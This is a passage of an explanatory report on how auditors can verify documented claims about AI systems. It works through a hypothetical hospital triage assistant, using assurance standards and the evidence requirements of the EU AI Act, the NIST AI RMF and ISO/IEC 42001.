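# What evidence auditors can accept that an AI system behaves as documented

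## What an auditor needs before accepting a claim about an AI system

An AI audit examines an AI system against a fixed standard. It usually starts from documents in which the organization that builds or uses the system states what it is for, how accurate it is, who approves its outputs and where it should not be used. Regulators, customers and courts may later want to know whether those statements are true. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation". The paper uses "auditability" to mean the features of a system and of the organization around it that make such an evaluation possible, such as traceable data and logs that an outsider can reach. A system can be auditable even if nobody can explain how it arrives at its outputs, as long as the right records exist.

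Most documentation records what an AI system is supposed to do. An auditor has to establish whether a particular version of the system produced the documented outputs on particular inputs during a particular period. Even an honest and thorough design document can't show this, because it predates the outputs.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program, which it calls its triage assistant, to read referral letters from general practitioners and flag the patients a specialist should see soon. The hospital's documentation contains the sentence "The triage assistant flags urgent referrals reliably." This is a documented claim, a statement in a system's documentation about what the system does. An auditor can neither accept nor reject it as it stands, for reasons that accountants worked out before anyone audited AI.

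### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call checking such a statement an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use worldwide. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) gives the general rules for engagements that cover anything other than historical financial information. Two of the IAASB's standards for financial audits, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 315 on identifying the risks of error, add useful detail. Neither binds an auditor of AI systems, but the IAASB accepts that its financial audit standards can guide other engagements.

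Some of these standards are changing. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is an updated edition of the general standard, and the IAASB (2026) has issued amendments on the use of outside experts that apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The 2019 revision of ISA 315 applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021, according to the New Zealand edition, the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020). The older text of ISA 500 remains in force; the Irish edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023). The IAASB (2026) published a draft replacement for ISA 500 in August and is taking comments until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. The Australian standard setter expects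 about 18 months between approval and application (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026), so auditors will probably work under the older text until about the middle of 2029.

An assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the hospital, answers for the subject matter, which is the assistant's handling of referrals. The auditor (the "practitioner" in the standard) examines the subject matter. The intended users rely on the auditor's conclusion, and here they might be the regional health authority and the practices that send the letters. Someone measures the assistant's handling of referrals against fixed criteria and states the result, for instance that the assistant caught 96% of urgent referrals. The auditor then gathers evidence on whether that statement is materially wrong and gives a written conclusion.

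Before accepting an engagement, the auditor must expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence, and the criteria must be suitable, which the IAASB defines as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The hospital's word "reliably" does not meet this standard, because one auditor might read it as nine urgent referrals in ten, another as 99 in a hundred, and a third might want to know how quickly the flag appeared. "Urgent" is also open to different readings. If the hospital will not clarify the claim, the auditor must decline it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the work.

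The hospital may write the criteria itself, but they are unsuitable if the result would mislead the people who rely on it. For example, a criterion that defined an urgent referral as one with "urgent" in the subject line would be precise but worthless.

The auditor also agrees on a level of assurance, either reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor makes the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states an opinion ("in our opinion, the hospital's statement is fairly stated"). For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance midway because there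 isn't enough evidence for the higher level.

### Enough evidence, and of the right kind

At either level the auditor needs sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency means quantity and appropriateness means quality, which depends on relevance (the logical bearing of the evidence on the question) and reliability (how far the auditor can trust it). The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but IAASA cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, a hundred thousand log entries that the triage software generated about itself may be less useful to an auditor than four hundred letters that two specialists have read.

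Whether evidence is relevant can depend on the direction in which the auditor works. IAASA illustrates this with unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can start from the debts in its books. An auditor who suspects that debts are missing won't find them there and has to start elsewhere, such as with later payments or suppliers' statements. The triage claim resembles the second case because the main concern is urgent patients whom the assistant passed over. Rereading the letters it flagged would reveal false alarms but no misses. To find misses, the auditor has to start from all the letters that arrived, or from patients who later turned out to be seriously ill, and check what the assistant did in each case.

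For reliability, auditors use a rough ranking by source:

- Evidence from outside the audited party, the organization whose system is under examination, is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Inside evidence gains weight when effective controls governed its production.
- What auditors see or do themselves is better than what they infer or hear about.
- Written evidence is better than spoken, and IAASA adds that originals are better than copies.

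By this ranking, a list of referrals from a regional referral service is stronger evidence than the hospital's own spreadsheet, and an auditor's own rerun of stored letters is stronger evidence than an engineer's account of a rerun. The ranking has exceptions, because an outside source can be ignorant or, like the company that sold the assistant to the hospital, have a stake in the answer.

Some evidence that organizations offer is weak. Auditors may question the nurses who work with the assistant, but inquiry alone ordinarily cannot show that a control worked or that there are no material errors. Watching the assistant for a morning shows only how it was used that morning, and staff may behave differently with an auditor in the room. A signed statement from management is necessary evidence, but the IAASB does not accept it as sufficient on its own for anything the statement covers. The auditor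 also has to test whether any figures the hospital supplies are accurate and complete.

The draft of the new ISA 500 tightens several of these points. According to the AUASB, auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, rather than "consider" them as in the older text. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliable information. It treats information as audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, so AI logs would not yet be evidence when a hospital hands them over. The draft would also delete guidance that lets financial auditors accept records as genuine, though they would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. ISAE 3000 contains similar guidance, which lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise.

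### Whether a control worked, and whether the records are complete

Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to spend time before six o'clock each day reading every referral that the assistant left unflagged. An auditor can ask whether this control would catch a missed patient if the nurse performed it as written (design), whether the hospital has put it into practice (implementation), and whether it worked throughout the period (operating effectiveness). The definitions in the XRB edition of ISA 315 make a related distinction between policies, which are statements of what people should do, and procedures, which are the actions that carry them out.

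A control's design, existence and operating effectiveness each need their own evidence. For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, auditors evaluate the design of the relevant controls over the information they are checking, and confirm by more than interviews that the controls exist. They must also test whether the controls operate effectively if they intend to rely on them, or if other procedures alone would not yield enough evidence. In practice, the auditor decides in advance what counts as performing the control and what counts as a deviation, then searches the period for both. For example, if a nurse must make a timed entry for each unflagged referral by six o'clock, an unflagged referral with no entry by then is a deviation. Assurance about a period is harder to obtain than assurance about a single date, and the auditor draws no conclusion about whether the control will keep working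 after the period ends.

Auditors also ask whether the recorded events happened and whether every relevant event was recorded. ISA 315 calls these occurrence and completeness. A log can be accurate in every entry and still omit events, which can reverse the result for a detection rate. Suppose the assistant's log contains 500 urgent referrals, 480 of them flagged, for a rate of 96%. If 20 more urgent letters arrived as scanned images that the software could not open, and it neither flagged nor logged them, the true rate is 480 out of 520, or 92.3%. An auditor can discover the missing letters only from an independent record, one written by a component or body that the audited party's system does not control.

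### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts these rules to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email. On Zhao's definition a claim is auditable when its author has specified four things:

1. the policy against which to judge the actions, and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, with the writer of each one named;
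4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

A claim has to name the policy, the actions, the period and the writers of the record before anyone looks at the evidence. The policy serves as the criteria, and the actions and period are the subject matter. The writers have to be named because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In an example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The claim is contradicted if a complete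 approval log shows no approval for even one of those emails. If the server has lost the log for the hour when an email was sent, the verdict on that email is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a missing record does not prove that nobody approved the email.

A claim is therefore easier to contradict than to support. The case is invented, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment. The verdicts are not assurance opinions, since the method sets aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. The method is most useful as a disciplined way to write claims.

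For the hospital, "flags urgent referrals reliably" becomes: "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, triage assistant version 3.2 flagged at least 95% of urgent adult referrals from general practitioners within one hour of receipt, with urgency defined by triage policy T-4, version 2."

| Element | Original sentence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | Policy T-4, version 2, which defines "urgent" and sets the one-hour limit; assistant version 3.2 |
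| Actions and period | All referrals, at any time | Adult referrals from general practitioners, 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | None | List of referrals received (regional referral service); flags, times and version numbers (assistant's log, run by the hospital's IT team); urgency of each referral (two specialists who have not seen the flags) |
| Decision rule | "Reliably" | Urgent referrals flagged within an hour, divided by all urgent referrals, must be at least 95%, with missing records counted both ways |

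The last entry needs a different rule from Zhao's for "every action" claims because it states a rate. One missed patient contradicts "every" but is compatible with 95%, and a few missing records may not matter either. Let *U* be the number of urgent referrals with complete records, *F* the number of those that the assistant flagged in time, and *m* the number of referrals for which the flag or the specialists' judgment is missing. The true rate is at least *F*/(*U* + *m*), which assumes that all *m* were urgent and the assistant missed them, and at most (*F* + *m*)/(*U* + *m*), which assumes that all were urgent and it flagged them in time. The claim is supported if the lower figure is at least 95% and contradicted if the upper figure is below 95%. Otherwise, the auditor cannot decide from these records.

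The assistant flagged 388 of the 400 urgent referrals on record in time, or 97%. If records for six other referrals are missing, the worst case is that it flagged none of them in time, which gives 388/406, or 95.6%, and the claim is still supported. If twelve are missing, the rate could be anywhere from 94.2% to 97.1%, and the claim is undecidable even though nobody has found another error. If the assistant had flagged only 370 in time, the best case with twelve missing would be 92.7%, which would contradict the claim. The auditor has to know how many records are missing, so the list of referrals has to come from outside the hospital. The calculation also assumes that the specialists read every letter. An auditor who checks only a sample also has to allow for sampling error.

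The rewritten claim covers less than the original. It leaves out children and referrals from other hospitals, and it does not cover whether flagged patients saw a specialist sooner. It also does not count false alarms, so an assistant that immediately flagged every letter would score 100%. Complete criteria include every factor that could change the users' decisions, so the hospital needs a second claim, with its own four elements, that limits the share of non-urgent letters flagged.

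### What AI changes

A programmer writing ordinary triage software might enter a rule that flags any letter mentioning chest pain in a patient over 40, and an auditor could read that rule. The assistant's behavior comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit past examples. No line of code sets out what the assistant will do with a given letter, so the auditor learns less from inspecting the design and has to rely more on the outputs. Verma and colleagues count this opacity among the main technical barriers to AI auditing. They add that many developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, an organizational barrier that may also leave the auditor without a good account of how the system was developed.

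Many language models pick their words partly at random, so the assistant may flag a letter on one run and not on the next. This variation doesn't undermine a claim about last quarter, because those outputs are already fixed and the claim is checked against the records. But it makes reruns weaker evidence, because the assistant may flag a stored letter when the auditor resubmits it even if it didn't flag the patient in August.

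AI systems also change often. A supplier may replace the underlying model, and hospital staff may adjust instructions or thresholds between releases. ISAE 3000 allows auditors to reuse evidence from an earlier engagement only after they determine whether changes since then affect its relevance. For an AI system, auditors may need to repeat that check several times within one period, and a single quarter's detection rate may be an average across versions that behaved differently.

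Referral letters are also free text. Nobody can list every way a doctor might describe a stroke, so no set of test letters can cover every description the assistant will receive.

An accountant could object that ordinary audits already face all of these problems. Companies change their software constantly, and under ISA 315 auditors look at how a company manages program changes. Credit officers and claims handlers exercise judgment that nobody has fully specified, and they are not perfectly consistent, but auditors still test their decisions. Financial statements contain valuations from complex models, and IAASA sets out how to assess the experts who build them. Zhao largely agrees, presenting the conditions for agents as tests that audit practice already applies but that agents make harder to meet.

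The objection applies to the whole framework of claim, criteria, evidence and conclusion, and the standard setters have so far acted as if it does. The IAASB chose principles over technology-specific rules for its new evidence standards. Its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists "AI and cybersecurity assurance" only as a proposed addition to the technology matters that the board tracks.

It holds less well for two shortcuts that ordinary audits depend on. The first is checking the company's records against someone else's. Financial records usually have a counterpart at a bank or supplier, for example, but an AI agent's log, as Zhao observes, has none by default. Nobody outside the hospital holds a copy of the flag, although the general practitioner keeps a copy of the letter. The second shortcut is testing an automated control once or a few times and then relying on the company's change controls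 for the rest of the year. Auditors of conventional software often do this because a fixed rule treats every case of the same kind alike. But a correct flag on one letter is poor evidence about the next letter, which describes a different illness in different words. So the auditor has to test the assistant much as one would test a human reviewer, by checking many decisions spread across the period, and has to establish which version was running for each decision.

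## What the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 require organizations to show

An auditor who knows exactly what the hospital claims still needs records to check the claim against. The hospital and its supplier mostly keep the records they are told to keep, and three texts influence which ones those are. The EU AI Act is a law. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organization uses to run its AI work. Certification firms certify organizations that meet it.

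All three mix four kinds of material. A document describes the system or a plan. A process record shows that somebody carried out a step, such as signing off a release. A test result shows what the system did with chosen inputs under set conditions. Observed behavior is what the system did in use. The hospital's claim is about observed behavior, because it covers how the assistant handled real letters from July to September 2026. A provision that produces only documents can give the auditor criteria and a statement of what the system was designed to do, but no evidence of how the assistant handled those letters.

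### Who has to comply with the EU AI Act, and from when

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the medical device regulation.

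Most of the duties fall on the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The company that sold the triage assistant is therefore the provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

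The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 11 to 17. Articles 43 and 72, on conformity assessment and monitoring, are outside the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems and so have little effect until the classification rules apply. A system already on the market when its date arrives stays outside the rules unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

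If the triage assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, so the Act did not require anyone to record what the assistant did in the summer of 2026. If the supplier never changes the design significantly, the duties may not apply until 2030, and then only because public hospitals use the assistant. An auditor can use the provisions as a guide to good records, but can't yet assume that the records exist.

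### What goes into the technical documentation

*Article 11* of the amended EU AI Act requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also give the authorities and notified bodies, the outside assessors that member states designate, enough information to judge this for themselves.

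The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and most of them are descriptions. The provider states the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, its general logic, the expected output and its quality, the origin of the training data, and the measures for human oversight. An auditor can take criteria from these descriptions. For example, the assistant's file might show what the supplier means by an urgent referral and whether it intended the software to read scanned images, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular letter.

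The item on validation and testing covers the procedures, the test data, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A report in this form is both a test result and a process record. The date lets an auditor check that the testing came before the release, and the signature identifies a person who is responsible for the contents and whom the auditor can question. Because the item requires "all" reports, a provider that ran five tests is not allowed to file only the best one.

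Annex IV does not require the person who signs a test report to be independent, so the engineer who built the system may sign it. It also does not expressly require each report to name the version tested, because it lists the version as a separate item. If the supplier tested version 3.1 in March and released version 3.2 in May, the signed report could be accurate about 3.1 but not cover 3.2.

The provider must also state the accuracy it expects, overall and for specific groups of people, and explain why its metrics are appropriate. For instance, the triage supplier would have to justify measuring the share of urgent letters flagged without counting false alarms. The file must describe how the provider will evaluate performance after sale, including its monitoring plan. It does not have to include the findings of that monitoring, so a complete file may contain no record of how the system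 has performed for any customer.

Smaller companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, explains what the file should contain and how to retain it.

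### Declared accuracy, logs and monitoring

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It sets no figure for "appropriate", and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect it.

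This declaration is a documented claim that an auditor can test. Suppose the supplier declares that the assistant catches 96% of urgent letters, measured on 2,000 letters from three other hospitals. The signed test report is direct evidence for the declaration. If the hospital's auditor finds a rate of 91% in use, the declaration may still describe the test accurately, because the test used different letters. The shortfall is evidence about whether the assistant performs consistently and whether the instructions mentioned the circumstances that lowered the rate, such as handwritten letters.

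The European Commission's *Article 12* says a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events (logs) over its lifetime, so the requirement concerns what the product can record. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose), to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Beyond that, aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. For the triage assistant, Article 12 does not name the letter, the flag, the time or the software version as a required entry.

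Remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database, is the one use with a list of fields. The system must be able to log at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

An auditor can look for each of these entries and use them to check for false matches. They are much less useful for finding people whom the system failed to recognize, because the list omits inputs that produced no match. It also omits the software version.

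Article 72 mainly concerns observed behavior. The provider must collect, document and analyze data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, to judge whether they still comply. The data may come from deployers, so the triage supplier would depend on hospitals to report missed patients. The original Act called for a mandatory template for the monitoring plan. The European Union dropped it in 2026 to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission is to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This flexibility makes results harder to compare, because one supplier may count missed patients while another counts complaints.

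Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which they may scale to their size and must set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These documents must cover, among other things, how the provider keeps records, which tests its staff run before, during and after development, and how often they run them. Process records exist only once staff follow the procedures. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone tested version 3.2 before its release needs the record of that test, because the procedure shows only that someone should have run it.

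### When an outsider may test the system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider does this assessment itself for most uses in Annex III, following the procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. Annex VI requires no new test of the system, and nobody outside the company has to see the documentation before the sale. Auditors would therefore class the assessment as internal evidence, whose weight depends on the company's controls over how it was produced.

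Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments. Providers of those systems may still choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards drafted at the Commission's request to match the law. VDE, a German engineering association that also certifies products, says the notified-body route is required when the relevant standards or the Commission's own specifications are not available.

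The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body may do, and its powers grow as less intrusive methods fail:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.
3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests.
4. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate".
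5. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means without success, and makes a reasoned request. Trade secret and intellectual property law still applies.

A notified body can run its own tests without inspecting the model's internals. It could send the triage assistant several hundred letters that the supplier has never seen and have specialists judge the flags. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own, but it can get access to the model only as a last resort. Annex VII doesn't say when a body should be dissatisfied. A body that finds the signed reports convincing need not run any tests, so an EU certificate may rest entirely on the provider's own. The certificate must contain all information relevant to evaluating conformity, but Annex VII doesn't specifically list who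 ran the tests.

After issuing the certificate, the body carries out periodic audits to confirm that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. It may visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it may run additional tests on the certified systems. The provider must tell the body about any change that could affect compliance.

For products under Annex I, such as the triage assistant, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, and that procedure also covers the AI Act's requirements. The notified body has the same powers over data, tests and models. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all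 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot use this option until such standards or specifications exist for every requirement.

For some high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any required outside assessment. It delegates the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

All these tests concern a system's conformity with the Act. A notified body that tests version 3.2 on 500 letters learns what that version does with those letters, which is good evidence of capability. The hospital's auditor still has to find out what happened to the letters that arrived between July and September.

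### The supporting standards

The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are meant to turn them into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment. A system that complies with a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity" once the Official Journal of the European Union cites the standard. Authorities that think the system breaks the law then have to prove it. The presumption gives the provider a legal advantage, but an auditor should not treat it as evidence of what the system did.

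CEN and CENELEC have published one of these standards, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, which helps providers comply with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces it as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard covers how a company organizes its work, so it is among those least directly concerned with a system's observed behavior.

According to the announcement, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come. The standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, is a draft, and VDE calls it forthcoming. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and submitted it for reference in the Official Journal, and the reference has appeared there. CEN-CENELEC mention no such reference for EN 18286, so a provider should look for one before claiming the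 presumption.

### The NIST framework

The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the framework's outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Organizations may select the outcomes that suit them, and NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist. The claim "We follow the NIST framework" is therefore too vague for an auditor to test unless the organization names the outcomes it selected and explains what would count as achieving them.

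In the NIST framework, the evidence on behavior comes mainly from the "measure" function. Under MEASURE 2.1, an organization documents its test sets, metrics and tools, so that others can repeat the tests or notice gaps in them. Under MEASURE 2.5, it demonstrates before deployment that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalize beyond the conditions of development. Under MEASURE 2.4, it monitors the system's behavior in production.

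MEASURE 2.3 is the most demanding of these outcomes for an auditor's purposes. The organization measures performance, which must be "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". An honest test result may not hold under different conditions, even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose the triage assistant catches 98% of urgent letters that arrive as typed text and 70% of those that arrive as legible scans. If 5% of the urgent letters in the supplier's test set are scans, the overall rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70%, or 96.6%. At a hospital where 30% of them are scans, the same software catches 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 70%, or 89.6%.

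NIST does not define "similar", so someone has to decide which differences between settings matter. For the assistant, these might include the format of the letters, the mix of illnesses, the habits of local doctors, the software version, and the threshold for raising a flag. An auditor would want the hospital to list them before the test, because afterwards it is easy to argue that any two settings are similar enough. NIST also allows the organization to measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively", so a panel of nurses who found the flags sensible might satisfy MEASURE 2.3, even though their opinion would not support a claim of 95%.

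NIST observes that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias. But under MEASURE 1.3, the reviewers can all be internal experts, as long as they were not front-line developers of the system.

Under MEASURE 2.13, the organization evaluates whether its metrics and test processes work, and documents the result. The hospital could compare the rate that the supplier's test predicted with the rate in the following quarter. If the test predicted 96.6% and the hospital finds 89.6%, either the test conditions were not similar to the hospital's or something changed after the test. An auditor can use such comparisons over several quarters to judge whether to trust the next test.

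NIST published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces AI 200-2, a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organization starts from its objectives and puts together a series of tests, which the draft calls "Events" and "Tools", to produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. NIST chose a flexible method because uses of AI vary so much. An auditor could compare such an assessment with the objectives behind it, but two organizations that follow the method may produce results that are not comparable. Comments on the AI 200-2 draft closed on 6 October. A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models.

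The other draft, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides one template for datasets and another for models. Using the templates is voluntary, but they contain requirements, so an auditor could check whether a document conforms. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final text to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work.

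The draft does not cover whole AI systems because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practice for them less mature, and they leave it to future work. They count only a model's architecture and parameters as the model, which excludes filters and other software that process its output. They say they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others.

This is a serious gap for an auditor. For example, the 20 scanned letters that the triage software could not open never reached the model, so the model's documentation could be complete and correct without mentioning them. Public documents may also omit details on purpose, because evaluation results that help a customer choose a model can help an attacker too. An auditor should therefore expect to need more than the public version.

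### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization rather than to a particular AI system. Clause 8.1 requires the organization to plan and control its processes, set criteria for them, and keep enough records of them to be confident that staff carried them out as planned. Under clause 9.1, the organization decides what to monitor and measure, how and when, and keeps the results as evidence. The results can include the AI system's behavior if the organization chooses to measure it. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, by objective and impartial auditors, to check whether the management system meets the standard and whether the organization has put it into effect.

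Annex A contains more specific controls, and four of them bear on evidence about a system:

- **Verification and validation (A.6.2.4).** The organization defines and documents how it will check the system, and the criteria for doing so. The control leads to test results, but the organization sets the pass mark.
- **Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6).** It defines and documents what the system needs in operation, including monitoring of its performance. This can produce observed behavior.
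- **Technical documentation (A.6.2.7).** It decides which documents users, partners and authorities need, and supplies them.
- **Event logs (A.6.2.8).** It decides when the system should keep logs, which must at least include the time when the system is in use.

An organization may leave out ISO/IEC 42001 controls if it justifies the omission, so an auditor has to find out which ones it adopted. The control on event logs goes further than Article 12 of the EU AI Act because it covers logging in use, not only the ability to log. Like Article 12, though, it doesn't list the fields to record, so a log of start-up times and error codes might satisfy it.

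NIST has published a table that matches the outcomes in its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table uses the numbers of the guidance in Annex B, which correspond to the controls in Annex A. Monitoring in production (MEASURE 2.4) corresponds to clause 9.1 and to the controls on operation and event logs. Documentation of test sets (MEASURE 2.1) corresponds to verification, technical documentation and some other controls. For performance in conditions similar to deployment (MEASURE 2.3), NIST lists data quality and operation and monitoring, but not verification and validation. Because the table only shows which subjects the two texts share, good data controls would not demonstrate anything about performance, and an auditor would still ask to see the test.

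A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Commission found the standard useful for setting up an AI management system, but the standard's goals and definitions did not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore requested the standard that became EN 18286.

### Which records would settle a claim?

The table compares the three texts by the kind of evidence they call for.

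| | EU AI Act | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; high-risk duties start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Voluntary; revision in progress | Voluntary; certification available |
| Documents | Technical documentation, instructions for use, monitoring plan | Test sets, metrics, tools, limits of validity | Technical documentation, criteria for processes |
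| Process records | Signatures on test reports; quality management records | Reviews of metrics and test processes | Internal audits; records that staff followed the processes |
| Test results | Test logs and reports behind the declared accuracy | Performance in conditions similar to deployment | Verification and validation against the organization's own criteria |
| Observed behavior | Ability to log; monitoring after sale | Monitoring in production | Performance monitoring; event logs in use |
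| Who checks | The provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems and many products | Nobody, unless the organization arranges it | Internal auditors, plus a certification firm if the organization wants a certificate |

One could object that none of the three texts specifies which records would show whether a given statement is true. The hospital's rewritten claim illustrates this. All three texts could lead the hospital or its supplier to keep some kind of log, but not necessarily one with times and version numbers. None requires the outside list of referrals, the specialists' judgments of urgency or the rule for missing records.

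The objection is overstated for other claims. If the supplier claims that version 3.2 caught 96% of urgent letters in its own tests, Annex IV identifies the test logs and signed reports as the records to check, although the auditor must still confirm the version. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 names the log fields that show when an operator used the system and who verified a match. The law is least specific about which records would support claims about performance over a period of ordinary use.

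There is a good argument against having the three texts list which records support each claim. The same rules have to cover triage, hiring and border control, and no legislator could write such a list for every field or keep it current. Similarly, in assurance engagements, ISAE 3000 gives general tests of sufficiency and relevance for almost any subject matter, and auditors decide which records meet them. European product law also leaves technical detail to standards. VDE reports that the draft conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, includes the types of evidence required for each of the Act's requirements.

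This justifies the gap in the general rules, but little fills it yet. The draft standard organizes evidence by legal requirement, so it should help a notified body judge whether the supplier's product has appropriate accuracy. The hospital's statement about one quarter's referrals is not a legal requirement, so the standard may never cover it.

Auditors cannot fill the whole gap either, because they usually arrive after the events. They can choose among existing records and gather some new evidence, such as the specialists' rereading of the letters. But if nobody logged which version was running in August and no other record shows it, auditors cannot determine whether the claim about version 3.2 is true. Someone has to decide which records to keep before the period begins, and the hospital is best placed to do so because it makes the claim. It could write the outside list of referrals, the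 log fields and the rule for missing records into its contract with the supplier before the assistant processes its first letter.

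## Documents and certificates as evidence

The hospital's auditor will probably see documents before any logs. The supplier can send its technical documentation and test reports, the hospital has its triage policy and approval forms, and either may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Documents are easy to collect and read, so auditors may be tempted to rely on them for claims the documents cannot support.

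### What a document can establish alone

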